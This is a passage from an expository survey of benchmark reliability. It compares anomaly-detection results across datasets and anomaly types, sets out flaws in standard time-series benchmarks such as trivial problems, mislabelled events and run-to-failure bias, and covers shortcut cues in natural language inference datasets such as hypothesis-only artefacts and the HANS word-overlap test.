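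Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, reran the four generators on 46 datasets and published the average area under the ROC curve for each method and anomaly type. The table shows five of their methods. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that a few splits can separate from the rest. PCA flags points that do not fit the main directions in which the data vary. HBOS builds a separate histogram for each feature, so it is similar to the quantile check but more refined.

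| Detector | Local | Global | Dependency | Clustered | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.912 | 0.999 | 0.895 | 0.835 | 0.910 |
| Isolation forest | 0.885 | 0.997 | 0.782 | 0.969 | 0.908 |
| PCA | 0.864 | 0.993 | 0.626 | 0.979 | 0.865 |
| HBOS | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.600 | 0.970 | 0.853 |
| LOF | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.879 | 0.447 | 0.794 |

HBOS is nearly perfect on global anomalies but not much better than chance on dependency anomalies, as expected of a method that scores each feature separately. LOF's 0.447 on clustered anomalies is below chance, so it tends to rate them as more normal than the normal points. LOF's rank depends on which anomaly types are included. It has the lowest overall mean of the five detectors, but without the clustered anomalies its mean would be 0.910, second only to kNN's 0.935.

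Kar and colleagues' method has the highest mean across the four types, 0.922, although it is not first on any of them. Its lead over kNN is not statistically significant. The mean weights the types equally, so a user whose anomalies are nearly all local would still do better with LOF.

Knowing the anomaly type can help more than having labels. Han and colleagues also tested detectors that learn from examples of known anomalies. On local anomalies, all but one did worse than LOF however many labels they had. The exception, XGBOD, needed labels for more than half of the training anomalies to beat it. They suggest that local anomalies differ so much from one another that a detector cannot learn from a few examples what the others look like. Clustered anomalies are alike, so a few labels were enough to beat the best unsupervised method.

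### A trivial detector on ADBench

Röchner and colleagues compared their quantile check with three deep-learning detectors (DTE, GOAD and DeepSVDD) and the one-class support vector machine on the ADBench datasets. They trained all five methods on normal data only. DTE ranked first by area under the ROC curve and the quantile check second, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

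A method could therefore get a respectable rank on ADBench by detecting only extreme values in single features. (Wu and Keogh found even simpler solutions to some time-series datasets, many of which can be solved with a single line of code.) But finding no significant differences among five methods does not prove that they are equally good. The comparison also left out kNN and LOF, and it included DeepSVDD, which had finished last among the unsupervised methods in Han and colleagues' own tests. Still, the result weakens the case for treating a small gain on ADBench as evidence of a better understanding of anomalies. It would be sensible to include the quantile check in any such comparison, since it takes very little computation.

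### Real datasets and a different winner

Generated anomalies have known types, but they may not resemble the anomalies people meet in practice. Bouman and colleagues tested 32 unsupervised detectors on 52 real datasets. They ran each detector with a range of reasonable settings and averaged the results, because a user without labels cannot tune a detector. They set aside three datasets on which nearly every detector was close to chance.

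Bouman and colleagues then grouped the remaining datasets by which detectors did well on them, and found two groups. LOF and its relatives did well on 12 datasets, labelled "local", and poorly on most of the other 37, labelled "global".

| Detector | 12 "local" datasets | 37 "global" datasets | All 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN (mean distance) | 0.740 | 0.774 | 0.766 |
| LOF | 0.713 | 0.603 | 0.630 |
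| Extended isolation forest | 0.614 | 0.824 | 0.773 |

The extended isolation forest, a variant that can split the data along slanted lines, performed best on the global datasets and had the highest overall average. A version of kNN that uses the mean distance to the *k* nearest neighbours performed best on the local datasets.

The group names are an interpretation, because nobody inspected the anomalies to see whether they were local. Saying that local methods do well on the local datasets is also partly circular, because those datasets were chosen on the basis that local methods do well on them. Two variants of a handwriting dataset, one built to contain local anomalies and the other global ones, provide some independent support for the names, since each ended up in the expected group. Bouman and colleagues warn that the division may be an oversimplification.

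LOF did best on local anomalies in ADBench, but kNN did best here, perhaps because the two studies used different kinds of data. ADBench's generator places local anomalies around bell-shaped clusters and adds no other type of anomaly, which is close to what LOF was designed for. In five of the 12 real datasets with local anomalies, more than 20% of the points are labeled anomalous, and in one, a set of voice recordings for detecting Parkinson's disease, 75% are. With that many anomalies, an anomaly's neighbours are often anomalies too, so LOF scores it as normal.

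The two studies also used different settings. ADBench used a single default setting for each detector, whereas Bouman and colleagues averaged LOF's results over values of *k* from 5 to 30, which penalises a detector that works well only at some of them. Neither study isolates the effects of these differences, so their relative importance is unknown.

The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. The gap between 0.740 and 0.713 is not statistically significant with only 12 datasets, and kNN was a close second to LOF on local anomalies in Kar and colleagues' tests. Both methods are good choices for local anomalies, but there isn't enough evidence to tell which is better.

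Another disagreement concerns CBLOF, a detector that groups the data into clusters and scores points by their distance to a large cluster. It had the best average in ADBench and by far the worst in Bouman and colleagues' study, at 0.519. The original version multiplies the distance by the size of the cluster. Without that step, it scored 0.741 in the same study, so the two benchmarks may have tested different versions of CBLOF.

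### How the mix of datasets decides the ranking

Like the mix of grammar and dialogue questions in the earlier example, the mix of datasets can reverse a ranking. An invented case shows where the lead changes hands. Detector A scores 0.90 on every local dataset and 0.60 on every global one. Detector B scores 0.65 and 0.95. If a share *p* of the datasets is local, their averages are:

$$A = 0.90p + 0.60(1 - p) = 0.60 + 0.30p$$

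$$B = 0.65p + 0.95(1 - p) = 0.95 - 0.30p$$

A has the higher average only if 0.60*p* is more than 0.35, so more than about 58% of the datasets must be local. With 12 datasets, seven local and five global, the two tie at 0.775. With eight local and four global, A wins by 0.80 to 0.75, and with six of each, B wins by the same margin. Many benchmarks, including ADBench, compare average ranks instead of average scores. By average rank, A would come first in the tied case because it wins on seven of the 12 datasets.

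The same calculation works for real detectors, using figures from Bouman and colleagues. LOF leads the extended isolation forest by 0.099 on local datasets and trails it by 0.221 on global ones. LOF would have the higher average only if more than about 69% of the datasets were local, and in their collection the share is 24%. LOF ranked much higher on a different collection, in an earlier comparison by Campos and colleagues, where it was among the best methods. Bouman and colleagues attribute this mostly to the small number of datasets in that study and their low share of anomalies.

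LOF's varying performance has been described as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. Average scores cannot reverse this way when two detectors run on the same datasets, because a detector that is better on both the local and the global group is also better overall. They can reverse when the averages come from papers that use different mixes of local and global datasets. Suppose detector C scores 0.80 on local datasets and 0.95 on global ones, while D scores 0.75 and 0.90. If C's paper uses eight local datasets and two global ones, its average is 0.83. If D's paper uses two local and eight global, its average is 0.87, so D appears better although it is worse on both types.

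All of this can happen even when researchers choose datasets honestly, though they can also pick a mix that suits their method. Public collections are mostly convenience samples, so if 24% of the datasets in one are local, that figure describes the collection and not the anomalies that pumps or hospitals produce.

### Images: other objects, defects and logical faults

The type of anomaly also matters for images. A common way to build an image benchmark is to take a classification dataset and treat one class as normal and the others as anomalies. Han and colleagues did this for ADBench, with the other classes making up 5% of the images. In CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the detector might have to find trucks and frogs among cats. On a production line, a detector instead has to find a scratch on one of thousands of nearly identical parts. MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured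 objects and materials, tests for defects of this kind.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, tested the same detectors on both. An encoder, a neural network trained beforehand on other images, first turned each picture into a list of numbers, which the detectors took as input. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for two detectors with two encoders.

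| Anomalies | Encoder | Isolation forest | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other object classes (CIFAR10) | ViT | 0.876 | 0.519 |
| Defects (MVTec AD) | ViT | 0.808 | 0.842 |
| Other object classes (CIFAR10) | ResNet18 | 0.627 | 0.696 |
| Defects (MVTec AD) | ResNet18 | 0.745 | 0.763 |

With the ViT encoder, LOF is barely better than chance at finding other objects but beats the isolation forest at finding defects. LOF may miss other objects, such as trucks, because the encoder puts them close together and LOF overlooks compact groups. With the older ResNet18 encoder, LOF is ahead on both datasets, so the reversal depends on the encoder as well as on the type of anomaly. A claim that one detector is better than another "on images" would need to specify both.

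The MVTec LOCO dataset separates structural defects, such as scratches, dents and contamination, from logical defects, where every part of the picture looks fine but the arrangement is wrong. For example, a box of pushpins in the dataset should have exactly one pin in each compartment. A box with two pins in one compartment is faulty, although it contains no damaged pin and no unfamiliar material. A detector that compares small patches of the picture with patches from normal pictures can easily find a scratch but still miss the extra pin, much as the quantile check misses a pump whose speed and current do not match.

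A single average hides this difference. If a detector finds every structural defect (a score of 1.00) but ranks logical defects at random (0.50), its equally weighted average is 0.75, the same as that of a detector that scores 0.75 on both. The second detector is better for a manufacturer worried about missing parts, which are logical defects, while the first is better for one worried only about scratches, which are structural.

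A method's performance also depends on the required output. Röchner and colleagues cite BMAD, a medical imaging benchmark, in which methods that store examples of normal images identified abnormal scans well but located the abnormal region only roughly. Methods that train one network to imitate another were generally better at locating it.

### Benchmarking by scenario

Röchner and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare detectors within scenarios instead of looking for the best detector on a mixed collection. A scenario is a group of applications with the same technical requirements. These include the type of anomaly, how rare anomalies are, the kind of data, whether labels exist, whether the system must respond in real time and whether false alarms or missed anomalies do more harm. The field of application does not directly define a scenario, so two medical datasets may belong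 to different scenarios, and a hospital database and an astronomical survey may share one if both need a batch search for unknown kinds of error in similar data.

They answer several objections to the plan. One is that the broad collection gives researchers a common reference point, while dozens of small benchmarks would make methods hard to compare. Another is that more scenarios give a new method more chances to win one by luck. If five equally good detectors compete in 20 scenarios and chance decides each winner, any given detector has a 99% probability of winning at least one, and its inventors could then publish that one.

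Röchner and colleagues agree that nobody should define an objective just to make a method look good. They argue that the application should determine the scenario and its metric, and that researchers can still report the usual overall results alongside the specific ones. They would create a scenario only if it covers a minimum number of applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which the detectors perform the same.

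This reply addresses cherry-picking only if researchers choose the scenarios before seeing the results and report all of them. It does not solve the shortage of data. Bouman and colleagues' 12 local datasets were too few to distinguish kNN from LOF, and a scenario that also specified the share of anomalies and the number of features would include even fewer datasets.

When a user does not know which type of anomaly to expect, Bouman and colleagues recommend the distance to the *k*-th neighbour, which did well across their whole collection but was not the best on either group. In this case, the overall average is a useful guide to a safe choice if the user's problem resembles the collection.

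Software may be able to make part of the choice. Sylligardos, Paparrizos and colleagues (2025), in *MSAD*, compared 12 time-series detectors and also found that accuracy depended on anomaly type. LOF was accurate on series whose anomalies differed from one another but poor on heartbeat recordings with many similar ones. They trained classifiers that take a series as input and pick a detector for it. On new series from fields in the training data, the best classifier did better than any single detector used on every series. On series from a field absent from the training data, picking one detector was no better than averaging the scores of all 12. Combining several detectors was about as accurate as the full average and took much less time.

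Researchers can use a broad collection of datasets and still compare methods for specific scenarios. Keeping the collection fixed prevents anyone from choosing datasets to suit a method, and publishing results for each type of anomaly alongside the average lets readers weight the types themselves. However, most real datasets do not record which types of anomaly they contain, so someone would have to classify the anomalies first.

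## Defects in the standard time-series anomaly datasets

Sorting anomalies by type helps only if the labels are right and the problems are hard enough to separate good detectors from bad ones. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that the most popular time-series datasets often meet neither condition. They examined four collections that most papers of the time used. Yahoo's collection has 367 series, some from real traffic to its systems and some synthetic. The collection from Numenta, a software company, includes server metrics, advertising clicks and taxi demand. NASA's contains telemetry from a satellite and from the Curiosity rover on Mars. OMNI, now usually called SMD (Server Machine Dataset), covers 28 machines at an internet company, with 38 measurements for each.

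Wu and Keogh concluded that most of the individual series in the standard datasets have at least one of four flaws: the anomaly is trivially easy to find, anomalies make up an unrealistic share of the data, the labels are wrong, or the anomaly comes at the end of the recording.

### Anomalies that one line of code can find

Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if a single line of standard MATLAB code solves it. The line may use basic operations, such as a mean or the difference between neighbouring readings, but not a ready-made learning algorithm. For the Yahoo series they used one template:

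$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| > u \cdot \text{mean}_k + c \cdot \text{std}_k + b$$

This flags a reading if the jump from the previous reading exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the mean and standard deviation of the jumps in a moving window of *k* readings. Setting *u* to 0 or 1 excludes or includes the mean, *c* weights the standard deviation, and *b* is a constant. A second version drops the absolute value, so only upward jumps count.

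If *u* and *c* are both zero, the threshold is just *b*. The temperatures 20.1, 20.3, 19.9, 35.0 and 20.2 from the earlier example have jumps of +0.2, −0.4, +15.1 and −14.8. With *b* = 1, the first version flags both the rise to 35.0 and the fall after it, while the second flags only the rise.

| Part of the Yahoo collection | Series | Solved with *b* alone | Solved with moving statistics | Total solved |
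|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (real) | 67 | 30 | 14 | 44 (65.7%) |
| A2 (synthetic) | 100 | 40 | 57 | 97 (97.0%) |
| A3 (synthetic) | 100 | 84 | 14 | 98 (98.0%) |
| A4 (synthetic) | 100 | 39 | 38 | 77 (77.0%) |
| All | 367 | 193 | 123 | 316 (86.1%) |

For comparison, Wu and Keogh cite a detector that combines three kinds of neural network and has about a dozen settings. Its inventors reported an accuracy above 0.90 on a subset of the same collection.

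The comparison is not quite fair, because Wu and Keogh chose *k*, *c* and *b* for each series by brute-force search, using the labels to check whether they had succeeded. Someone monitoring a new pump has no such labels, so 86.1% is not an estimate of how well the line of code would work in use.

The search is a weaker objection to the claim that the problems are easy. Changing *b* cannot change which jumps are largest, so *b* alone solves a series only if the anomalies already have the largest jumps. In a series of 1,500 readings, a randomly chosen reading has a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the largest jump, and two randomly chosen readings have about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of having the two largest. The 193 series solved this way are therefore easy because of the data, not the search. The other 123 are weaker evidence, since each new pair of *k* and *c* is another chance to match the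 labels by luck.

Wu and Keogh did not publish a similar count for the other collections, but they judged that one line of code can also solve most of the Numenta and SMD examples. In about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly differs from the normal readings by orders of magnitude, and in others a varying signal suddenly becomes constant. They considered perhaps 10% of the NASA examples mildly challenging.

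### Recordings that are mostly anomalous

Detectors generally assume that anomalies are rare. But in the NASA recordings D-2, M-1 and M-2, one continuous stretch labelled anomalous makes up more than half of the test data. In about a dozen others, such a stretch makes up at least a third. A program that flags every reading in D-2 has perfect recall and a precision above 0.5, so its F1 is at least 0.67. If only 1% of the readings were anomalous, the same program would get 0.02.

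When a series contains many separate anomalies, recall can give the same score to detectors that differ in usefulness. Wu and Keogh imagine a weakening pump that fills a tank at the start of each day's production, with an anomaly around midnight on ten successive days. A detector that finds only the first anomaly and one that finds only the last both have a recall of 10%, but the first warning could prevent ten bad batches and the last only one. Numenta's scoring rule gives more credit for early detection, but Wu and Keogh report that almost nobody uses it because its results are so hard to interpret.

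### Missing events in the New York taxi labels

One of Numenta's most widely used series records taxi demand in New York from July 2014 to January 2015. Its labels mark five anomalies: the New York marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh plotted how much each stretch of the series differs from the stretch most like it, and found at least seven more events that seemed equally deserving of a label, including Independence Day, Labor Day, Martin Luther King Day, the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers involved in the death of Eric Garner, and a march ten days later. Wu and Keogh also attribute the marathon anomaly to the end of daylight saving time, which fell on the same day.

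Suppose detector A finds only the five labelled events and detector B finds all twelve. Against the original labels, A gets an F1 of 1, while B gets 0.59 because seven of its detections count as false alarms. If all twelve events should be labelled, the scores swap. A detector that finds only the seven unlabelled events would score zero on the original labels, which is why Wu and Keogh suspect that some published comparisons rated good detectors as failures.

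The labels mark Christmas as an anomaly but not Independence Day. Predictability does not explain the difference, since a taxi company knows both dates in advance and might reasonably not want an alarm on either.

The other collections have similar inconsistencies. In the NASA recording G-1, a signal freezes three times, but only one of these freezes is labeled as an anomaly. In one Yahoo series, part of a constant stretch is labeled anomalous and the rest normal. Wu and Keogh found nothing in the accompanying documents to justify the G-1 labels, but they acknowledge that the labelers may have had information that is not in the data.

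### Recordings that stop at the failure

Many machines run until they break, and the recording stops soon afterwards. The anomalies in the real Yahoo series and some of the NASA ones are therefore concentrated towards the end, a pattern Wu and Keogh call run-to-failure bias. As a result, a program that always flags the last reading has an excellent chance of being right without analysing the data.

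Suppose a benchmark has 100 recordings of 1,500 readings, each with one anomaly, and accepts any answer within 100 readings of it. If the anomalies were spread evenly, a program that always picked the last reading would be right about 7% of the time. If 40 of the recordings stop within 100 readings of the failure that is their anomaly, the program is right on at least those 40. A score of 45% on this benchmark would therefore not show that a real detector had learned much about failing machines.

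### Why no score would be enough

Wu and Keogh concluded that no score on these datasets would show that a detector is useful. They would suspect an error or even fraud behind a perfect F1, because a good detector's output should differ from the labels where the labels are wrong. They would expect decades-old methods to match an F1 of 0.9. An average lead of 20% over a rival would not persuade them either, because the better detector can get the lower score on data like the taxi series.

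Wu and Keogh's argument is more convincing about absolute scores than about comparisons between detectors. Wrong labels do not always favour the worse detector, and a large lead across hundreds of series could still reflect a real difference. Wu and Keogh did not correct the labels and rescore the detectors, which would be necessary to find out how often such errors reverse a ranking. Still, they advised researchers to abandon all four collections and to discount papers that relied mainly on them.

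### The UCR Anomaly Archive

They also released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, which is separate from the same university's classification archive. Each of its 250 series begins with a normal stretch for training, and the rest contains exactly one anomaly. A detector gives the anomaly's most likely location, which is marked right or wrong, and its score is the share of series it gets right. According to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia, 2026), an answer can miss the anomaly by up to the anomaly's own length on either side, or by 100 readings if the anomaly is shorter than that, and still count as right.

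Wu and Keogh asked hundreds of research groups for data and received none, so they assembled the archive themselves. They used two main methods to make sure that the labels were right:

- They used a second recording to confirm a natural anomaly. In one series, a pulse signal from a patient has a subtle irregularity between readings 5,400 and 5,600. An electrocardiogram recorded at the same time shows an abnormal heartbeat there and nowhere else.
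- They inserted a plausible anomaly into normal data. One series records the right foot of a person with an uneven walk. Wu and Keogh replaced a single step with a step by the weaker left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers could find it by eye.

They deliberately kept a few trivial problems, because some real faults are obvious. Some industrial software, for instance, records a missing value as −9999.

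In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos object that one anomaly per series is unrealistic, since nearly all earlier real-world datasets have several per series. Labelling only the most prominent anomaly can also leave other unusual stretches unlabelled, which would repeat the fault in the taxi data. Many of the archive's anomalies are also artificial.

The format also makes the task easier, because every series contains an anomaly and the detector only has to locate it. A pump operator has no such guarantee, and a detector that locates every anomaly in the archive could still raise constant false alarms on a healthy pump. Wu and Keogh accept that the format does not measure false alarms and say that researchers should test for them separately.

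### What TSB-AD kept and removed

Liu and Paparrizos released a broader replacement, TSB-AD, in 2024. It has 870 univariate and 200 multivariate series from 40 datasets. Four people inspected the candidate series and removed those with inconsistent labels, too many anomalies or too little context to show what was normal. The dataset tables in their paper, *The Elephant in the Room*, show how much of each older collection was kept.

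| Collection | Series collected | Series kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 367 | 259 | 71% |
| Numenta | 58 | 28 | 48% |
| NASA, satellite | 54 | 27 | 50% |
| NASA, Mars rover | 27 | 16 | 59% |
| SMD | 28 | 22 | 79% |
| UCR Anomaly Archive | 250 | 228 | 91% |

The curators did not remove series just for being trivial, noting that sophisticated detectors sometimes fail on trivial anomalies. Most of the easy Yahoo series must therefore remain. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the 367 series with one line of code, and the curators removed 108. Even if all 108 were among those 316, 208 of the remaining 259 (80%) would still be solvable with one line, unless the curators altered them.

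The curation may also favour existing methods. Liu and Paparrizos ran a set of detectors on the candidate series and treated success by at least one as a sign of good labels. They allowed for correctly labelled anomalies that are hard to detect. But when they turned single channels of multivariate recordings into univariate series, they kept only those on which the best detector's score was in the top 40% by every measure they used. This rule would have excluded a channel with a real anomaly that no current detector could find.

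TSB-AD records whether a dataset contains point anomalies, which are single unusual readings, or sequence anomalies, which are unusual stretches. Six of the 23 univariate datasets contain both types, and the other 17 contain only sequence anomalies. Different detectors do best on each type. TimesFM and Chronos ranked first and third on point anomalies. Both are foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many time series, and they flag readings that differ from their forecasts. A nearest-neighbour method and a method based on fitting polynomials did best on sequence anomalies. Liu and Paparrizos suggest that the foundation models struggle with long anomalies because they forecast one value at a time from a limited number of recent readings. Once an anomaly has lasted for a while, those readings are anomalous too.

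### Simple and deep detectors

Wu and Keogh knew of no paper with strong, reproducible evidence that deep learning outperformed much simpler methods at time-series anomaly detection. In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two. Their main simple method was PCA, which scores sensor readings by how badly they fit the main directions of variation in normal data. On multivariate data, it scores each moment separately, without using the order of the readings.

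They compared it with six published deep detectors on SMD and on recordings from two water-system test facilities, SWaT and WADI. GDN was the best of the six on every dataset. The F1 scores in the table do not use point adjustment, a scoring rule that can make even random anomaly scores look excellent.

| Dataset | PCA error | GDN |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.833 | 0.810 |
| WADI, all 127 sensors | 0.501 | 0.347 |
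| WADI, 112 sensors | 0.655 | 0.571 |
| SMD | 0.572 | 0.526 |

Some papers leave out 15 of WADI's sensors without explaining why, and this raises GDN's score by more than any change of method in the table.

Sarfraz and colleagues then trained a linear model to imitate each of several neural networks. The imitation of GDN scored 0.808 on SWaT, compared with 0.810 for GDN itself. So on this dataset, anything GDN had learned that a linear model couldn't reproduce did little to help it detect anomalies.

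These results mostly concern the old kind of benchmark. SMD is one of the four collections that Wu and Keogh criticised, and Sarfraz and colleagues report that researchers should stop using SWaT. They also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data, as the papers they were checking had done. PCA did well on the four series they included from the UCR Anomaly Archive, but they did not run the published deep detectors on those series.

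In 2024, simple methods still led the univariate ranking on TSB-AD. Sub-PCA, which applies PCA to short stretches of the series, ranked first. Neural networks did better on the multivariate series, where a convolutional network and OmniAnomaly, a recurrent network, were among the top three.

More recent results are more favourable to neural networks. *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) trained a small convolutional network to turn short stretches of a series into lists of numbers. A new stretch gets a high anomaly score if its list is far from those of normal stretches, so the method is a nearest-neighbour detector with a learned measure of distance. *No Scale Left Behind* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced MSCAD, which learns to reconstruct normal data at three time scales at once, using transformers, the type of network behind most language models. MSCAD now scores higher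 than PaAno on both parts of TSB-AD. The benchmark's preferred metric is a version of the area under the precision-recall curve that tolerates small errors in timing. On the univariate series, MSCAD scores 0.57 by this metric, PaAno 0.52 and Sub-PCA 0.42.

More elaborate networks are not always better, however. Anomaly Transformer, a well-known detector from 2022, scores only 0.12. Coulaud and colleagues found that a plain autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs its input, could do very well with careful tuning. The next table compares the ordinary areas under the precision-recall curve from the two 2026 studies on the 350 univariate test series.

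| Detector | Type | Guo and colleagues | Coulaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCAD | Transformer autoencoder | 0.52 | – |
| Plain autoencoder | Basic neural network | – | 0.47 |
| PaAno | Small convolutional network | 0.46 | – |
| DLinear | Linear model | – | 0.42 |
| TimesNet | Deep convolutional network | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Sub-PCA | Statistical | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Anomaly Transformer | Transformer | 0.08 | – |

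TimesNet scores more than twice as high in one column as in the other. Guo and colleagues took the scores of older detectors from earlier reports, whereas Coulaud and colleagues retuned TimesNet and changed how it processes the data. Reconstruction models read a series in short windows, and earlier benchmarks had placed these end to end, so the model reconstructed each reading only once. Coulaud and colleagues let the windows overlap and averaged the errors. This change alone raised the plain autoencoder from 0.37, level with Sub-PCA, to 0.47. MSCAD's lead over the older neural networks may therefore come partly from how little effort researchers had put into running those networks. MSCAD leads the tuned autoencoder by only 0.05, and the two studies did not use exactly the same procedure.

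The choice of dataset can reverse the ranking of two models. On the Yahoo series in TSB-AD, DLinear averages 0.91 and the plain autoencoder 0.47. On the UCR series, the autoencoder leads 0.21 to 0.10.

Coulaud and colleagues also ran their detectors on all 250 series of the original UCR archive. The autoencoder located 53.1% of the anomalies, and three transformers each located between 17% and 21%. The best result they quote from other papers is 72.8%, by GDFlex, which compares stretches of the series by distance. A distance-based method therefore has the best of these results on the UCR archive, although neural networks lead on TSB-AD as of late 2026.

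### Old data in current benchmarks

Researchers still use the four collections, partly because TSB-AD includes them. They supply 353 of the 870 series in its univariate part, or 41%: 259 from Yahoo, 38 from SMD, 28 from Numenta and 28 from NASA. The curators sampled the 350 test series so that the largest datasets would not dominate, but a high average on TSB-AD still partly reflects performance on Yahoo's easy problems.

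The UCR archive is also in regular use. In *HCFM* (October 2026), Saravanan, Luo and Madria tested a new detector on all 250 UCR series and on six multivariate datasets. No equally established replacement exists for the multivariate benchmarks. In *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), Correia, Goos and colleagues surveyed the field and concluded that every public dataset had at least one fundamental flaw and that researchers had no reliable way to compare methods.

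A newer approach is to cause faults deliberately and record when they happen. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, ran a cloud storage system for 18 hours at a time while disconnecting disks, cutting off servers or killing software processes. They released 215 recordings of 171 measurements each, labeled with the start, duration and target of every fault. This avoids the inconsistencies of the taxi labels because nobody has to decide by eye whether a stretch looks unusual.

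These labels can still be hard to interpret. The storage system is designed to keep working when parts of it fail, so the loss of one disk or process may barely affect the measurements. If a detector misses such a fault, the detector might be poor, or the data might contain no sign of the fault.

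## Correct answers reached without the capability

A benchmark can have correct labels and a sensible task and still give high scores to models that lack the capability. This happens when some other feature of the items predicts the label, which researchers call a shortcut. In ECG200, a heartbeat dataset in the UCR classification archive, a formatting mistake created one. According to *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016), the sum of the squared readings is enough to classify every series correctly. A program that computes this one number needs to know nothing about hearts. (The anomalies that one line of code can find are a different fault, since there the obvious feature really is the anomaly.)

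Most shortcuts come from how people collect the items. The best-studied example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences are related.

### Predicting the label from one sentence

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify the hypothesis as definitely true given the premise (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). For SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), two large datasets for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

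One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. A crowd worker wrote the entailed hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral one that the woman sells sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction that she is not taking money for them. All three labels are correct, but like many other workers, this one made the entailment vaguer than the premise, added a purpose to get the neutral sentence, and used "not" to get the contradiction.

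In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Because it never saw the premises, it could not judge whether a hypothesis followed from its premise.

| Test set | Always giving the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
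| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

In SNLI hypotheses, the words "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" suggest entailment, because workers replaced specific words with general ones. "Because", "tall" and "favorite" suggest a neutral hypothesis. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" suggest a contradiction, and so does "cat", probably because many premises describe dogs. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, so length is also a cue. Some of these habits may come from the workers' instructions, whose example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

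Training finds such cues because they reduce errors on the training examples, whether or not the model understands the premise. Suppose workers write 1,000 hypotheses for each label and use "not" in 300 of the contradictions, 50 of the neutral sentences and 50 of the entailments. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "not" will be right on 300 of those 400 sentences. If researchers set aside a random tenth of the sentences as a test set, "not" will predict contradiction about 75% of the time there too, so the rule will also raise the model's test score. To expose the rule, researchers need test items from another source, in which "not" is equally common under every label.

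Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test items into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap only partly supports this conclusion, because hard items may be difficult for other reasons, such as a doubtful label.

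### HANS and the word-overlap rule

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models take the shortcut of assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. Of the MNLI training examples with this kind of overlap, 2,158 support the shortcut and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time. The exceptions do little to discourage the shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, and a model can handle those with a separate rule.

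The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half are entailed, so word overlap does not predict the label. Some pairs test narrower versions of the rule that overlap means entailment. In some, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" is paired with the hypothesis "The actor danced". In others, it is a complete clause from the premise, as when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is paired with "The artist slept".

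McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. One was BERT, then among the best models. All four were nearly always right when the hypothesis was entailed. When it was not, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on HANS pairs that only swapped the subject and object. Language experts scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored 76%, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, which suggests their mistakes did not come from the overlap rule.

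The researchers then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. Most of the models did very well on HANS after this, but BERT's MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT therefore scored almost the same on MNLI when it followed the overlap rule as when it had largely stopped doing so. However, some of the improvement on HANS was specific to the templates. When the researchers left entailed passive sentences out of the extra training data, BERT got all of them wrong.

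### Current models on language inference

These results are now mainly of historical interest, though BERT still fails when trained in the old way. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailed word-overlap pairs in HANS. Large language models were already doing much better by 2024. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4 got 100% of the non-entailed word-overlap pairs right, 73.5% of the non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise, and 80% of those whose hypothesis repeats a complete clause. It got about 96% of the entailed pairs right, so a weaker form of the bias remained.

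In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models in November 2026, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. MNLI still contains cues that let a classifier score 54.3% from the hypotheses alone. To find out whether the language models need these cues, the researchers built 368 new items from text published after 1 September 2026. They wrote some in MNLI's style and others without its best-known cues. Two other language models drafted the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. The eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the items without the best-known cues, so they don't need those cues to draw these inferences.

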